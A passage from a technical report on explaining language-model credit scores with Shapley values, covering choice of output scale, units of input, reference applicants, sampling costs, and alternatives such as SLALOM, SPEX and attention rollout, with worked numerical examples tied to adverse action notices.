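A numerical output can be expressed as a probability or as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default. When the risk rises from 10% to 40%, the log-odds rise from −2.20 to −0.41. Utilisation accounts for 0.77 of this increase and the missed payment for 1.02. Their shares of the total are almost the same as on the probability scale, but the interaction shrinks from a third of the total to a tenth. Most of the apparent interaction came from the shape of the probability curve, because equal steps in log-odds change the probability more in the middle of the curve than at the ends.

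With three or more inputs, the ranking can also change. Suppose input A alone brings the risk to 2% and input B alone to 1%, but with a third input present, A brings it to 50% and B to 52%. B has the larger Shapley value in probability, but A has the larger one in log-odds, because going from 1% to 2% doubles the odds while going from 50% to 52% barely changes them.

Log-odds fit a conventional credit score better. If 20 points double the odds, multiplying the log-odds attributions by 28.9 converts them into points: 22.2 for utilisation and 29.5 for the missed payment, which together make up the 52-point drop in the first section. Log-odds also spread out probabilities near 0% or 100%. They are infinite for a written probability of exactly 0% or 100%, so a lender would have to cap written scores first. The usual attribution algorithm for boosted trees also divides log-odds, and anyone comparing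 a language model's attributions with a tree model's has to put both on the same scale.

### Fields and tokens

The natural units of input in a serialised application are the field and the token. Chaudhary and colleagues write each field as a compact pair, such as "age:50", and delete the whole pair. Deleting a single token can leave a different number. For example, deleting the "5" changes an applicant's age from 50 to 0, so the attribution measures the model's response to a nonsensical age.

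A lender might add up the token values for each field, but the sum is generally not the field's Shapley value. Suppose a model outputs 1 when the input contains both tokens of field A and the single token of field B, and 0 otherwise. The last token added gets the full credit of 1. Each of the three tokens is last in a third of the orderings, so each gets 1/3. Field A's tokens therefore sum to 2/3, but its Shapley value is 1/2 when each field is treated as one unit.

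| Unit of input | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fields | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the general rule in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), every necessary input gets an equal share in such all-or-nothing cases. If another model's tokeniser splits field A into four pieces, A's total rises to 4/5. A lender could switch vendors and find that long fields had gained importance, even if the two models scored every application identically.

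Adding up the Shapley values of a field's tokens gives the same result as treating the field as one unit when fields do not interact, because the tokens then only divide their own field's contribution. When fields do interact, the lender can use the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that divides the score among fields first and then divides each field's share among its tokens. Treating the field as the unit is simpler when the lender only wants a reason that the applicant can recognise.

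Token attributions can still expose a badly designed prompt. Azime and colleagues calculated them for several models and considered the results inconclusive overall, with no feature standing out consistently in the Ghanaian data. In the US examples, however, the most influential column was often the loan's identification number, which developers of tabular models normally drop before training. If that number really affects the score, the lender should remove it from the prompt, because it isn't an acceptable reason for a credit decision however the explanation is worded.

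Fields have boundaries of their own that a lender may need to redraw. LendingClub gave every loan a grade from A to G and a finer sub-grade from A1 to G5, so the sub-grade already contains the grade. AlMarri and colleagues kept both as separate fields, and the four models divided the credit between them very differently:

| Model | SHAP importance of grade | SHAP importance of sub-grade |
|---|---|---|
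| LightGBM | 0.013 | 0.062 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 0.038 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.025 | 0.004 |

Part of this contrast concerns which of two overlapping labels a model used, and this matters little to a borrower. Merging the two labels would give one figure for "loan grade". The lender would have to calculate that figure afresh, because adding the figures for the two columns would repeat the mistake of adding those for tokens. A grade is also a summary of risk, so telling an applicant that the grade was poor is close to saying that the score was too low, which Regulation B does not accept.

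### Events, passages and embeddings

The natural unit in an account history is the event, but scoring events separately can hide a pattern. Suppose that any missed payment in the history raises the predicted risk by 12 points, however many there are, and that one fall in salary raises it by 6. If an applicant has three missed payments, each gets 4 points, so the fall in salary ranks first in a list of events. If the lender groups the missed payments, they rank first with 12 points. Grouping by kind and period, for example "missed payments in the last six months", also gives a reason that the lender can reuse for other applicants.

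With a letter or a loan memo, the equivalent choice is between words and longer passages. Removing "not" from "has not missed a payment" reverses its meaning, so a sentence is usually the smallest sensible unit. But if the unit is a long passage, a steady job and a recent default may cancel out in one small attribution. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values to risk scores that language models produce from financial text. It argues that comparing the text with a single baseline preserves sensible financial rules, such as those requiring the attribution to move in the same direction as the risk. This supports the calculation, but the lender still has to choose how to divide the document into units.

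Some lenders may use a language model only to turn a document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the text, and have boosted trees compute the score from those numbers and the ordinary columns. As with Nubank's summary vector, SHAP would then assign contributions to individual dimensions, such as dimension 312, that mean nothing to an applicant. Adding up the contributions of all the dimensions does not reliably give the document's contribution either, for the same reason that adding up token contributions does not reliably give a field's. The lender can instead treat the two models as one, remove a passage from the document, compute a new embedding and record the change in the final score.

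### The comparison applicant

An attribution explains the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score, so it depends on which reference group is chosen. In an invented example, a log-odds score adds 0.03 for each percentage point of card utilisation and 0.2 for each recent credit inquiry, and the applicant has 60% utilisation and four inquiries. For a linear score like this, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the applicant's difference from the group's average, which gives 0.03 × (60 − average utilisation) and 0.2 × (4 − average inquiries).

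| Reference group | Average utilisation | Contribution of utilisation | Average inquiries | Contribution of inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 65% | 0.03 × (60 − 65) = −0.15 | 2 | 0.2 × (4 − 2) = +0.40 |
| Approved applicants | 30% | 0.03 × (60 − 30) = +0.90 | 1 | 0.2 × (4 − 1) = +0.60 |

Compared with all applicants, this person's main problem is the inquiries, and utilisation counts slightly in their favour. Compared with approved applicants, the main problem is utilisation. Both calculations are exact. Someone who has just been refused probably wants to know how they differ from the people who got a loan, which is a reason to compare them with approved applicants. But many approved applicants are far safer than those near the cut-off, and neither method in the commentary on Regulation B uses approved applicants as a whole. A lender that did so would have to show that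 its results are substantially similar to those of one of the two methods.

The same thing happens without averaging. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output is the product of two inputs that both equal 1. Each input gets half the credit if both are 0 in the reference, but the second gets all of it if the first is already 1 there. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that anyone who publishes an attribution should also publish its reference.

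For a linear score, the comparison group's averages are enough. A transformer generally needs a calculation against many applicants from the group, because its score for an average applicant usually differs from the group's average score. To save computation, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, condensed their loan data into five cluster centres, each the middle of a group of similar borrowers. They acknowledge that a different comparison group could change the attributions, but they did not test how much. Until someone tests this, their SHAP values for loans are better evidence about broad patterns than about the order of reasons for one borrower.

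A language model that receives no examples also lacks a natural reference group, since it has never been trained on this lender's applicants. Naudot and colleagues use the model's response to an empty prompt as the baseline. In credit, this baseline would not represent any applicant, and the attributions would include the effect of supplying any information at all. The comparison would not show an applicant how to become more like a successful borrower.

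### What it means to remove an input

The Shapley formula requires scores for incomplete applications. To get them, the lender can delete a field from the prompt, mark it as missing, write "unknown" or substitute another applicant's value. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which applies Shapley values to a model's answers about prices, mentions similar options: using a neutral value such as a long-run average, using an empty value or leaving the information out.

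Deleting a field is simple, but in credit a missing value is itself a signal. A blank income may mean that the applicant could not document it, and an empty credit file may belong to a young person or a recent immigrant. Suppose a model predicts a 35% risk when income is blank, 25% when it is $18,000 and 15% when it is $45,000. For an applicant who earns $18,000, income lowers the risk by 10 points if the lender compares it with a blank field, but raises the risk by 10 points if the lender compares it with $45,000. Only the comparison with $45,000 supports "insufficient income" as a reason. Writing "unknown" differs from leaving the field blank because it may suggest that the lender looked for the information and failed to find it.

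Substitution keeps the application complete but can create impossible applicants. If the lender replaces the sub-grade and keeps the grade, a loan can have grade A and sub-grade G5. The LendingClub data also include the loan amount, term and monthly instalment, so a $35,000 loan over 36 months could have a $55 instalment, which would repay less than $2,000. When a program adds fields one at a time in random order, on average a third of the profiles it scores take one grade field from the applicant and the other from the reference.

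A boosted tree applies its thresholds to a profile whose two grade fields contradict each other and returns a number. A language model may respond to the contradiction as it would to a typing error or a sign of fraud, and that response would then be included in the attribution for "grade". Merging the two grade fields into one unit removes the contradiction, and the lender can also merge loan amount, term, interest rate and instalment into one unit.

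Tabular foundation models allow a column to be removed more literally. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) delete a column from both the past cases and the new one, then rerun TabPFN, an early model of this kind. This requires no invented value and leaves the pre-trained network unchanged. But the prediction now comes from a different table, so the attribution describes how the score would change if the lender had never collected that column. Other columns can make up for the lost information, so a field that strongly influenced the actual score may appear less important.

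### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

There are two standard ways to fill in removed fields from a reference group:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the applicant's data for the fields in group $S$, $X$ is the data of a random member of the reference group, $X_{\bar S}$ is that member's data for the remaining fields, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The marginal version takes the missing values from anyone in the reference group. The conditional version averages only over members who share the applicant's known values, so it would never combine grade A with sub-grade G5. Fields in credit data are rarely independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree when the fields are independent and can otherwise produce different Shapley values.

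The choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values can change the leading reason for a decision. Suppose the application in the linear-score example also lists the unused share of the card limit, which is always 100 minus utilisation, and the model ignores this field. Against approved applicants, marginal values give utilisation +0.90, inquiries +0.60 and the unused share zero. Conditional values give utilisation and the unused share +0.45 each, because knowing one reveals the other, even though the model uses only utilisation. If inquiries are unrelated to utilisation, they keep +0.60 and become the leading reason.

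Conditional values can be nonzero for a field the model does not use. This is a serious objection to using them for an adverse action notice, since the stated reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Marginal values give zero to any field that has no effect on the model's output. But they depend partly on scores for applicants who could not exist, and the lender has probably never checked how the model behaves on those. Conditional values avoid such cases and can help validators look for proxies. If a model does not use age but age has a large conditional value, the score is tracking age through other fields.

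Marginal values with overlapping fields merged therefore seem the better starting point for giving reasons, with conditional values as a check on the model. Lenders that use SHAP on boosted trees have already chosen between the two, perhaps without noticing. According to Sarpong and Commey, one version of the tree algorithm uses a reference dataset to compute marginal values, and another approximates conditional values from the paths that the training data follow through the trees. The first section described the second version.

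### Conditional values from a tabular foundation model

Conditional values are hard to calculate because few past applicants match on several fields at once. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, use TabPFN to predict them. They record the existing model's score for each past case in a table and keep only the columns in group $S$. TabPFN predicts the score from those columns, and its prediction for the new case is the estimate of $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. They repeat this for every group of columns without retraining.

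The method could suit a language model that scores loan applications. The model would only need to score real, complete applications, never contradictory or half-empty prompts, because TabPFN would handle the missing fields. Olsen and Christensen did not test the method on a language model or on credit data.

In a simulation with eight correlated inputs and known Shapley values, TabPFN was the most accurate of the methods that predict scores in this way. Methods that assumed bell-shaped data were more accurate still, but the simulated data had exactly that shape. On real data about abalone, a shellfish, TabPFN reduced the error to 3.3% below the previous best method's and cut the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, although the two ran on different kinds of hardware.

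TabPFN did less well on models whose output jumps at thresholds, such as tree models. On a wine dataset scored by a random forest, its lowest error was 0.129, against 0.071 for a method that used random forests. The gap was smaller for a boosted-tree model of income, at 0.029 against 0.026. A lender explaining a tree scorecard would do better with a tree-based estimator. A language model's written scores also jump because they are rounded, so TabPFN may be less accurate on them than on token scores.

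A network's built-in handling of missing values is not automatically a neutral way to remove an input. On one version of the abalone data, Olsen and Christensen got an error of 6.50 when they kept the full table and marked the absent fields as missing for the new case only, compared with 1.14 when they dropped the columns. They think TabPFN's training tables rarely had whole columns missing. Olsen and Christensen's datasets had at most 14 inputs, and the number of groups doubles with each additional input.

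### Field order and wording

Changing the layout of a prompt can change the score even when the applicant's data stay the same. Azime and colleagues compared several ways of serialising the same applications, from a list of feature names and values to a sentence such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The best format varied with the country and the model, and more natural wording did not consistently help. Some formats also changed the gap in approval rates between men and women. Rewording the instruction had little effect on the US and Ghanaian data but a much larger effect on the German data.

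Broader tests suggest that the average effect of format is moderate. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) ranked five formats on 32 datasets and found that the best placed only 1.0 to 1.5 ranks above the worst on average. Hiding the column names hurt performance by a similar amount, and both effects were smaller than the benefit of a fuller prompt or more examples. *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025) found that GPT-5 was largely stable across formats on a medical dataset, while DeepSeek did noticeably better with one of them.

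Layout matters more when the prompt contains a whole table, such as one of past borrowers. The survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025) reports earlier work in which changes such as reordering the input cut performance on table tasks by up to 20%. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, had three models look up values in tables of 256 cells. For tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, the models were 42 to 54 percentage points more accurate when the table was written row by row than when it was written column by column. For tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, they were 35 to 59 points more accurate with the column-by-column layout. The models tended to find the right row but the wrong column with the row-by-row layout, and the right column but the wrong row with the column-by-column layout.

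A credit prompt with a few past borrowers and dozens of fields resembles the wide table. In a row-by-row layout, the model could confuse a borrower's income with that borrower's debt, and an attribution to "income" would then reflect the mix-up. Lookup is a simpler task than judging risk, though. A prompt about a single applicant, with each value next to its field name, should be less prone to this error.

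These experiments measured accuracy and fairness, but not how the leading reasons changed with the layout. If a new field order alters the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score, at least one attribution has to change. AlMarri and colleagues recommend varying the order and separators to test for such changes, but did not do so in their own SHAP analysis.

The layout also limits how a lender can remove a field. The lender can delete "age: 32" from a list without changing the rest, but removing the age from a flowing sentence means rewriting it, which changes the wording as well as the data. Scores are therefore easier to explain when the application is a plain list with a fixed order. If the order still affects the score, the lender can score each application in several orders and use the average for the decision. Averaging the Shapley values across those orders gives the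 Shapley values of the average score, so the explanation would match the score the lender used.

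## Calculating Shapley values for a transformer

Once a lender has chosen the output, the units of input and the reference group, the Shapley formula gives one correct answer, but calculating it exactly is rarely practical. A loan application with 21 fields has $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, possible groups of fields. If the lender fills in missing fields from five reference applicants, a single explanation takes more than 10 million model calls. The fast algorithm for trees doesn't work on transformers, so the lender has to estimate the values from a sample of groups.

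### Counting the model calls

A common estimator puts the fields in a random order, switches them one at a time between the applicant's values and the reference values, and records how much the score changes at each step. AlMarri and colleagues used it on LendingClub loans with 21 fields, four random orders and the five cluster centres described in the previous section. They count

$$4 \times (21+1) \times 5 = 440$$

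calls per applicant. They put the cost of KernelSHAP, which samples groups of fields and fits a weighted regression to the scores, at $5 \times 21^2 = 2{,}205$. At 440 calls each, the 250 applicants they explained would need 110,000 calls.

The figure of 440 is probably too low. According to the SHAP documentation, the program goes through each order forwards and then in reverse. The rule that AlMarri and colleagues used to set the number of orders also allows two evaluations per field in each order, which implies $4 \times 2 \times 21 \times 5 = 840$ calls. According to ModelOriented's documentation for a similar R program, each order also needs one evaluation for the starting point, which would bring the total to 860. The 250 applicants would then need 215,000 calls, and KernelSHAP would need about 2.6 times as many, instead of five times. The KernelSHAP figure is also rough, because the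 user decides how many groups to sample.

The reverse pass makes the estimate more accurate. In a single order, the later of two interacting inputs gets the whole interaction effect, and adding the reverse order splits it evenly between them. So one forward and one reverse pass give the exact Shapley values for the chosen reference applicants if the model has only pairwise interactions.

Merging overlapping fields also saves calls. The two mergers suggested in the previous section reduce the 21 fields to 17 units and the number of calls from 860 to 700. Eight units form only 256 groups, so an exact calculation with five reference applicants takes about 1,280 calls. The R function *permshap* calculates exact values by default for up to eight inputs.

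### Sampling error

With more than eight units, the lender usually has to accept some sampling error. If the estimate from one order has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $T$ independent orders has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. If $\sigma$ is 0.04, or four percentage points of default risk, the standard error with four orders is 0.02. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 64 orders, which is 13,760 calls per applicant with 21 fields and five reference applicants.

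An error of 0.02 is large enough to change the ranking of reasons. Suppose that the true values for two fields are 0.05 and 0.03, and that their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. The lender would rank the two fields wrongly about 24% of the time with four orders and about 0.2% of the time with 64. The standard deviation is invented, but the values are realistic. In AlMarri and colleagues' results, the average size of the attribution for annual income ranged from 0.014 to 0.037 across the three language models.

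Checking that the attributions add up to the score gap will not reveal sampling error. Each complete order starts at one score and ends at the other, so its steps add up exactly even if the lender runs only one order. Averaging over applicants does not fully remove the error either, because importance rankings usually average the attributions' absolute values, so positive and negative errors do not cancel.

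According to ModelOriented, the Python version of SHAP does not report standard errors. *permshap* reports them, and continues sampling until the estimates are precise enough or it reaches a limit on the number of orders. A lender using the Python version can run several small batches with different random orders and calculate the standard error from the differences between their estimates. The lender should also save the random seed, because nobody can reproduce the figures behind a disputed notice without it.

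### Token-level estimators

Some tools apply the Shapley idea to the words of a prompt. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes tokens from the prompt, generates a new response and measures how closely its wording matches the original. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent. The method works with any model that returns text, including one that gives no probabilities.

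The method is a poor fit for credit decisions because it measures similarity of wording. "The applicant will default" and "The applicant will not default" share most of their words, so the similarity may barely change even when deleting a token reverses the prediction. The scores also do not show whether a token raised or lowered the predicted risk.

The difference between the two averages is not generally a Shapley value either. If the calculation covers every group of tokens equally, it gives the Banzhaf value, a related measure that weights every group equally. In the earlier example, where a model outputs 1 only when three particular tokens are all present, each token has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values add up to only three-quarters of the output. *TokenSHAP* then rescales the scores, which hides the shortfall.

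Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. Assigning scores at random also produced a gap of 0.017, so the test provides only weak evidence that the method finds irrelevant words. In a separate test, sampling extra combinations improved on deleting each token in turn only when the sample covered at least 40% of all combinations. For a 20-token prompt, that means generating about 419,000 responses, and a serialised loan application is usually much longer than 20 tokens.

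### Why attention does not add up

More sampling cannot remove a different problem, which is that a single number per input may describe a transformer poorly. For a sequence of tokens, the equivalent of a points-based scorecard is an additive model:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_k)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(t_i).$$

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a single-layer transformer cannot represent such a model, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output. Their proof compares sequences that repeat the same token a different number of times. In an additive model, every extra copy of a token with weight $w$ changes the output by $w$. In the transformer, all $k$ copies have the same key vector, so each gets an attention weight of $1/k$. They also have the same value vector $v$, so the attention output is

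$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v=v.$$

This vector is the same for any number of copies $k$. The rest of the network receives only this vector and the token's own vector, which also does not depend on $k$, so the final output cannot change with $k$. An additive model's output must change with $k$, which is a contradiction.

The proof also covers several attention heads working in parallel and additive models whose weights depend on a token's position. It extends to deeper networks because, after the first layer, every position in both the shorter and the longer sequence holds the same vector, so each later layer also receives identical inputs. The proof also works for GPT-style models, in which a token can use only itself and earlier tokens, because the attention weights still sum to one.

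The proof assumes the network has no information about position. Real transformers usually add it, so two copies of a token have different vectors. Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little practical difference. To recover an additive model, the later parts of the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible sequence, and there are far more sequences than a network of realistic size could handle. This argument is about what a network is likely to learn and is not part of the proof.

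Fixed text around the repeated tokens also weakens the argument. BERT, for example, puts a special start token before the input, and the proof treats this start token as an ordinary token. If the network gives equal attention to the start token and each of $k$ copies of another token, the start token receives $1/(k+1)$ of the attention, so the network could in principle compute the number of copies from that share. The instruction in a credit prompt would have a similar effect. The strict impossibility result therefore does not cover a typical credit prompt, and the experiments on ordinary trained models matter more.

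### Experiments with repeated words

Leemann and colleagues built a dataset in which the true log-odds were additive. Its ten vocabulary words had fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and its sequences averaged 15 words. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on it, then tested them on sequences that repeated "perfect" different numbers of times. A simple fully connected network roughly reproduced the linear increase in log-odds with each repetition, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, and adding layers did not help.

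One four-layer BERT model gave the following scores:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

An additive model that fits the first four rows has to give "perfect" 2.5 points in first position and none in second. It would then predict −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT's score was 0.0, which is much closer to an average of the two words than to a sum.

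Additive models fitted the transformers' outputs poorly on ordinary sequences from the same dataset, as well as on long runs of one word. Long runs are rare in the training data, so the transformers might have behaved unusually on them. On the ordinary sequences, across 12 combinations of model and depth, an alternative that accounts for attention weights had a squared error 11% to 72% lower than a linear model's.

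Leemann and colleagues also calculated SHAP values for the repeated word. BERT's and GPT-2's values were above the true weight of 1.5 in short sequences and below it in long ones. The transformers had not learned the relationship in the data, though Leemann and colleagues treat the result as a failure of SHAP to recover it. If a model's score stays near 2.5 however often "perfect" appears, and is zero without the word, then SHAP values of 2.5 for one copy and 0.25 for each of ten copies correctly describe the model. A lender explaining a refusal needs to know what the model did, so these values are not wrong for that purpose. They would mislead an analyst who used them to learn how much each missed payment affects a borrower's risk.

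### What the proof means for Shapley values

For example, a model might score an account history by averaging the values of its events, where a higher score means more risk. A salary payment has a value of −1 and a missed payment has a value of +3. A history containing both events has a score of +1, and an empty history has a score of 0 by convention.

| Order of adding the events | Salary | Missed payment |
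|---|---|---|
| Salary, then missed payment | −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Missed payment, then salary | 1 − 3 = −2 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Shapley value | −1.5 | +2.5 |

The values add up to the score of +1, but removing the missed payment lowers the score from +1 to −1, a change of 2 rather than 2.5. The effect also depends on the length of the history. With nine salary payments and one missed payment, the score is −0.6, and removing the missed payment lowers it by only 0.4. Unrelated events therefore reduce the effect of the missed payment.

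Leemann and colleagues treat this kind of mismatch as a defect because readers can easily interpret attributions as a linear model, in which removing an input subtracts its attribution from the output. Shapley values do not predict the effect of a single removal, as the card utilisation example in the first section showed. The mismatch can happen in any model with interactions, including the boosted trees for which lenders already use SHAP, so the proof does not invalidate Shapley values for transformers. It does give a reason to expect interactions even between unrelated inputs, and makes it riskier to present a Shapley value as the amount an applicant could gain by fixing one problem.

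The length argument also does not directly cover a tabular transformer with a fixed set of columns. If there are always 21 columns, the network can give each one a weight of 1/21. The attention output is then the sum of the columns' values divided by 21, which is additive, and the later layers can pass it on unchanged. Finding out whether a trained tabular transformer behaves this way requires testing that model.

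The Shapley values also depend on how the lender removes inputs. Substituting another applicant's value keeps the number of columns the same, but deleting fields from a prompt or events from a history shortens the input and shifts attention to what remains, so the attribution partly measures the effect of length.

### SLALOM: two numbers for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose describing each token with two numbers. Their method, SLALOM, gives token $t_i$ a value $v_i$, which is the score the token would produce alone, and an importance $s_i$, which determines its weight when other tokens are present:

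$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}.$$

In SLALOM, an event's value is what it contributes alone, and its importance determines its weight relative to the rest of the history. In the two-event history, equal importances and values of −1 and +3 reproduce all the scores except the empty one, which SLALOM leaves undefined, and correctly predict that removing the missed payment lowers the score by 2. If the missed payment's importance were higher by $\ln 3$, it would get 75% of the weight and the score would be $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 1 = 2$.

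In theory, one can recover SLALOM's parameters with few model calls when the model follows this formula exactly. Scoring each token alone gives its value, and scoring pairs gives the relative importances. For 21 different tokens, this takes 41 calls. In practice, Leemann and colleagues found this procedure numerically unstable and used 5,000 samples instead.

The SLALOM paper compared methods on text reviews by removing up to ten tokens and predicting how the model's output would change. The more accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. With 5,000 samples each, it took 3.8 seconds per explanation and SHAP took 11.6. When the test used only the ranking of tokens, not the sizes of their scores, SHAP and the best version of SLALOM tied on average. An adverse action notice depends mainly on the ranking, so SLALOM's advantage in predicting the effect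 of removals might not improve the notice.

A lender would still have to combine the two numbers into one ranking. Leemann and colleagues suggest ranking tokens by $v_i\exp(s_i)$, but this does not follow from their derivative, $\alpha_i(v_i-F)$. Their formula drops $F$, the overall score, which can reverse the sign. For example, adding a third event with a value of +0.5 to the salary and the missed payment lowers the average from 1 to 0.83, but the formula lists that event as raising the risk. A lender using SLALOM to give reasons should therefore keep the full derivative or calculate the effect of removing each event.

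SLALOM also gives a token the same two numbers in every context and does not capture the meaning of phrases, so it cannot represent how "not" reverses "missed a payment". Leemann and colleagues recommend it only for models with attention-like behaviour, and they did not test it on credit data.

### Measuring interactions

Another approach is to keep the Shapley framework and report interactions separately. For inputs $i$ and $j$, the Shapley interaction index is

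$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the joint effect of the two inputs minus their separate effects, and the sum averages this difference over groups of the other inputs. The invented applicant has only two inputs, high card utilisation and a missed payment, so the index is $40-18-22+10=10$ percentage points. In the two-event history the index is −1, because each event dilutes the other.

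The number of possible interactions grows quickly. An application with 21 fields has 210 pairs and 1,330 triples, while a 500-word document has nearly 125,000 pairs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid checking them all by assuming that only a few have much effect. SPEX rewrites the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each combination $T$ of inputs:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|T\cap S|}F(T).$$

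For the invented applicant, the four coefficients are 22.5 for the empty combination, −6.5 for utilisation, −8.5 for the missed payment and 2.5 for the pair. Multiplying the two single-input coefficients by −2 gives Shapley values of 13 for utilisation and 17 for the missed payment, and multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives an interaction of 10. A lender should convert the coefficients before showing them to anyone, since the raw values have no obvious meaning.

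SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which inputs to hide. Each important combination of inputs leaves a distinctive pattern of sign changes in the model's outputs, which a decoder uses to identify the inputs in that combination. SPEX can therefore handle about 1,000 inputs. On long texts, it predicted the model's outputs after random deletions up to 20% better than methods that give each input one number.

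In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", such methods gave separate positive scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identified the two words as a pair. SPEX also helped explain why GPT-4o mini usually failed an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. It found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and two uses of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. A lender could use SPEX in the same way to check whether a model reacts to a stock phrase in a loan memo instead of the facts around it.

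SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using the observation that when a large combination of inputs matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Boosted trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's outputs on partly hidden text, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It predicted the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per input.

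Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison because it had done worse in earlier tests than predicting the average output. Those tests hid random sets of words, whereas Shapley values are only guaranteed to add up to the change in output between the empty and the complete input. The tests give a good reason not to use SHAP values to predict the score of an incomplete application, but they do not show that SHAP divides the total incorrectly.

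*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which is more suitable for a typical application form. Like ProxySPEX, it trains boosted trees to imitate the model, but it calculates the trees' interactions exactly and can then use the same samples to correct for differences between the trees and the model. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions, often by several orders of magnitude. Some of the models being explained were tree models, which could favour a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP also had lower error for TabPFN and language models.

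The correction becomes noisier as the number of inputs and the size of the combinations grow. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 inputs, and the LendingClub application has 21. For an account history with hundreds of events, they recommend using the trees without the correction unless the lender can use a very large sample. Without the correction, the explanation describes the trees' imitation of the model, so any error in the imitation carries over to the stated reason.

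### From an interaction to a reason

Even an accurately calculated interaction can be hard to use in a notice. The lender could list the invented applicant's 10-point interaction as a separate reason, ranked between the missed payment and utilisation, or split the points between those two reasons. The commentary on Regulation B leaves the choice open. A lender with one standard reason for each of 21 fields would also need up to 210 more reasons to cover every pair.

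Larger combinations are even harder to put into words. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to understand than separate attributions. On a question-answering dataset, SPEX often identified the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations were a flat list, while SPEX produces logical combinations. This agreement therefore does not show that people would understand how the model combined the sentences.

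Negative interactions create a different problem for applicants. The earlier model adds 12 points of risk for one or more missed payments. If an applicant has two, the interaction between them is −12, and each has a Shapley value of 6. If the applicant proves that one was an error, the risk does not fall, because the other still adds the full 12 points.

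## Using attention weights, gradients and internal activations

Sampling methods alter the application, run the model again and record the new score. A lender that holds the model's weights can also read the attention weights, calculate how sensitive the score is to each input, or change an internal activation and check whether the decision changes.

A lender that rents a language model through an API can't use these methods, because the API returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but no attention weights, gradients or internal activations. Huang and Chan (2026) acknowledge in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this restricts their gradient-based method to open models such as Llama and Mistral. Running an open model alongside the rented one doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation would describe a model that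 did not make the decision. The vendor could do the calculation, but the lender would need a way to check it. Lenders that train their own transformers, such as Nubank, have full access to the model's internals.

### Attention weights and rollout

The simplest method is to take the attention that the model's final position gives to each event or token and average it over the layers. This may need a special setting, because fast attention software does not store the weights. The experiments in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), for example, required a mode that stores them.

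An attention weight does not measure how much an event contributes to the score. Suppose a model gives 80% of its attention to an event with a value of 0 and 20% to an event with a value of +3. The score is 0.6, and all of it comes from the event with the smaller weight. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show whether an event raised or lowered the risk.

Averaging over the layers also ignores the way each layer mixes information between positions. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, traces this mixing by multiplying the layers' attention matrices:

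$$R=\tilde A_L\cdots\tilde A_2\tilde A_1,\qquad \tilde A_l=\tfrac12 A_l+\tfrac12 I.$$

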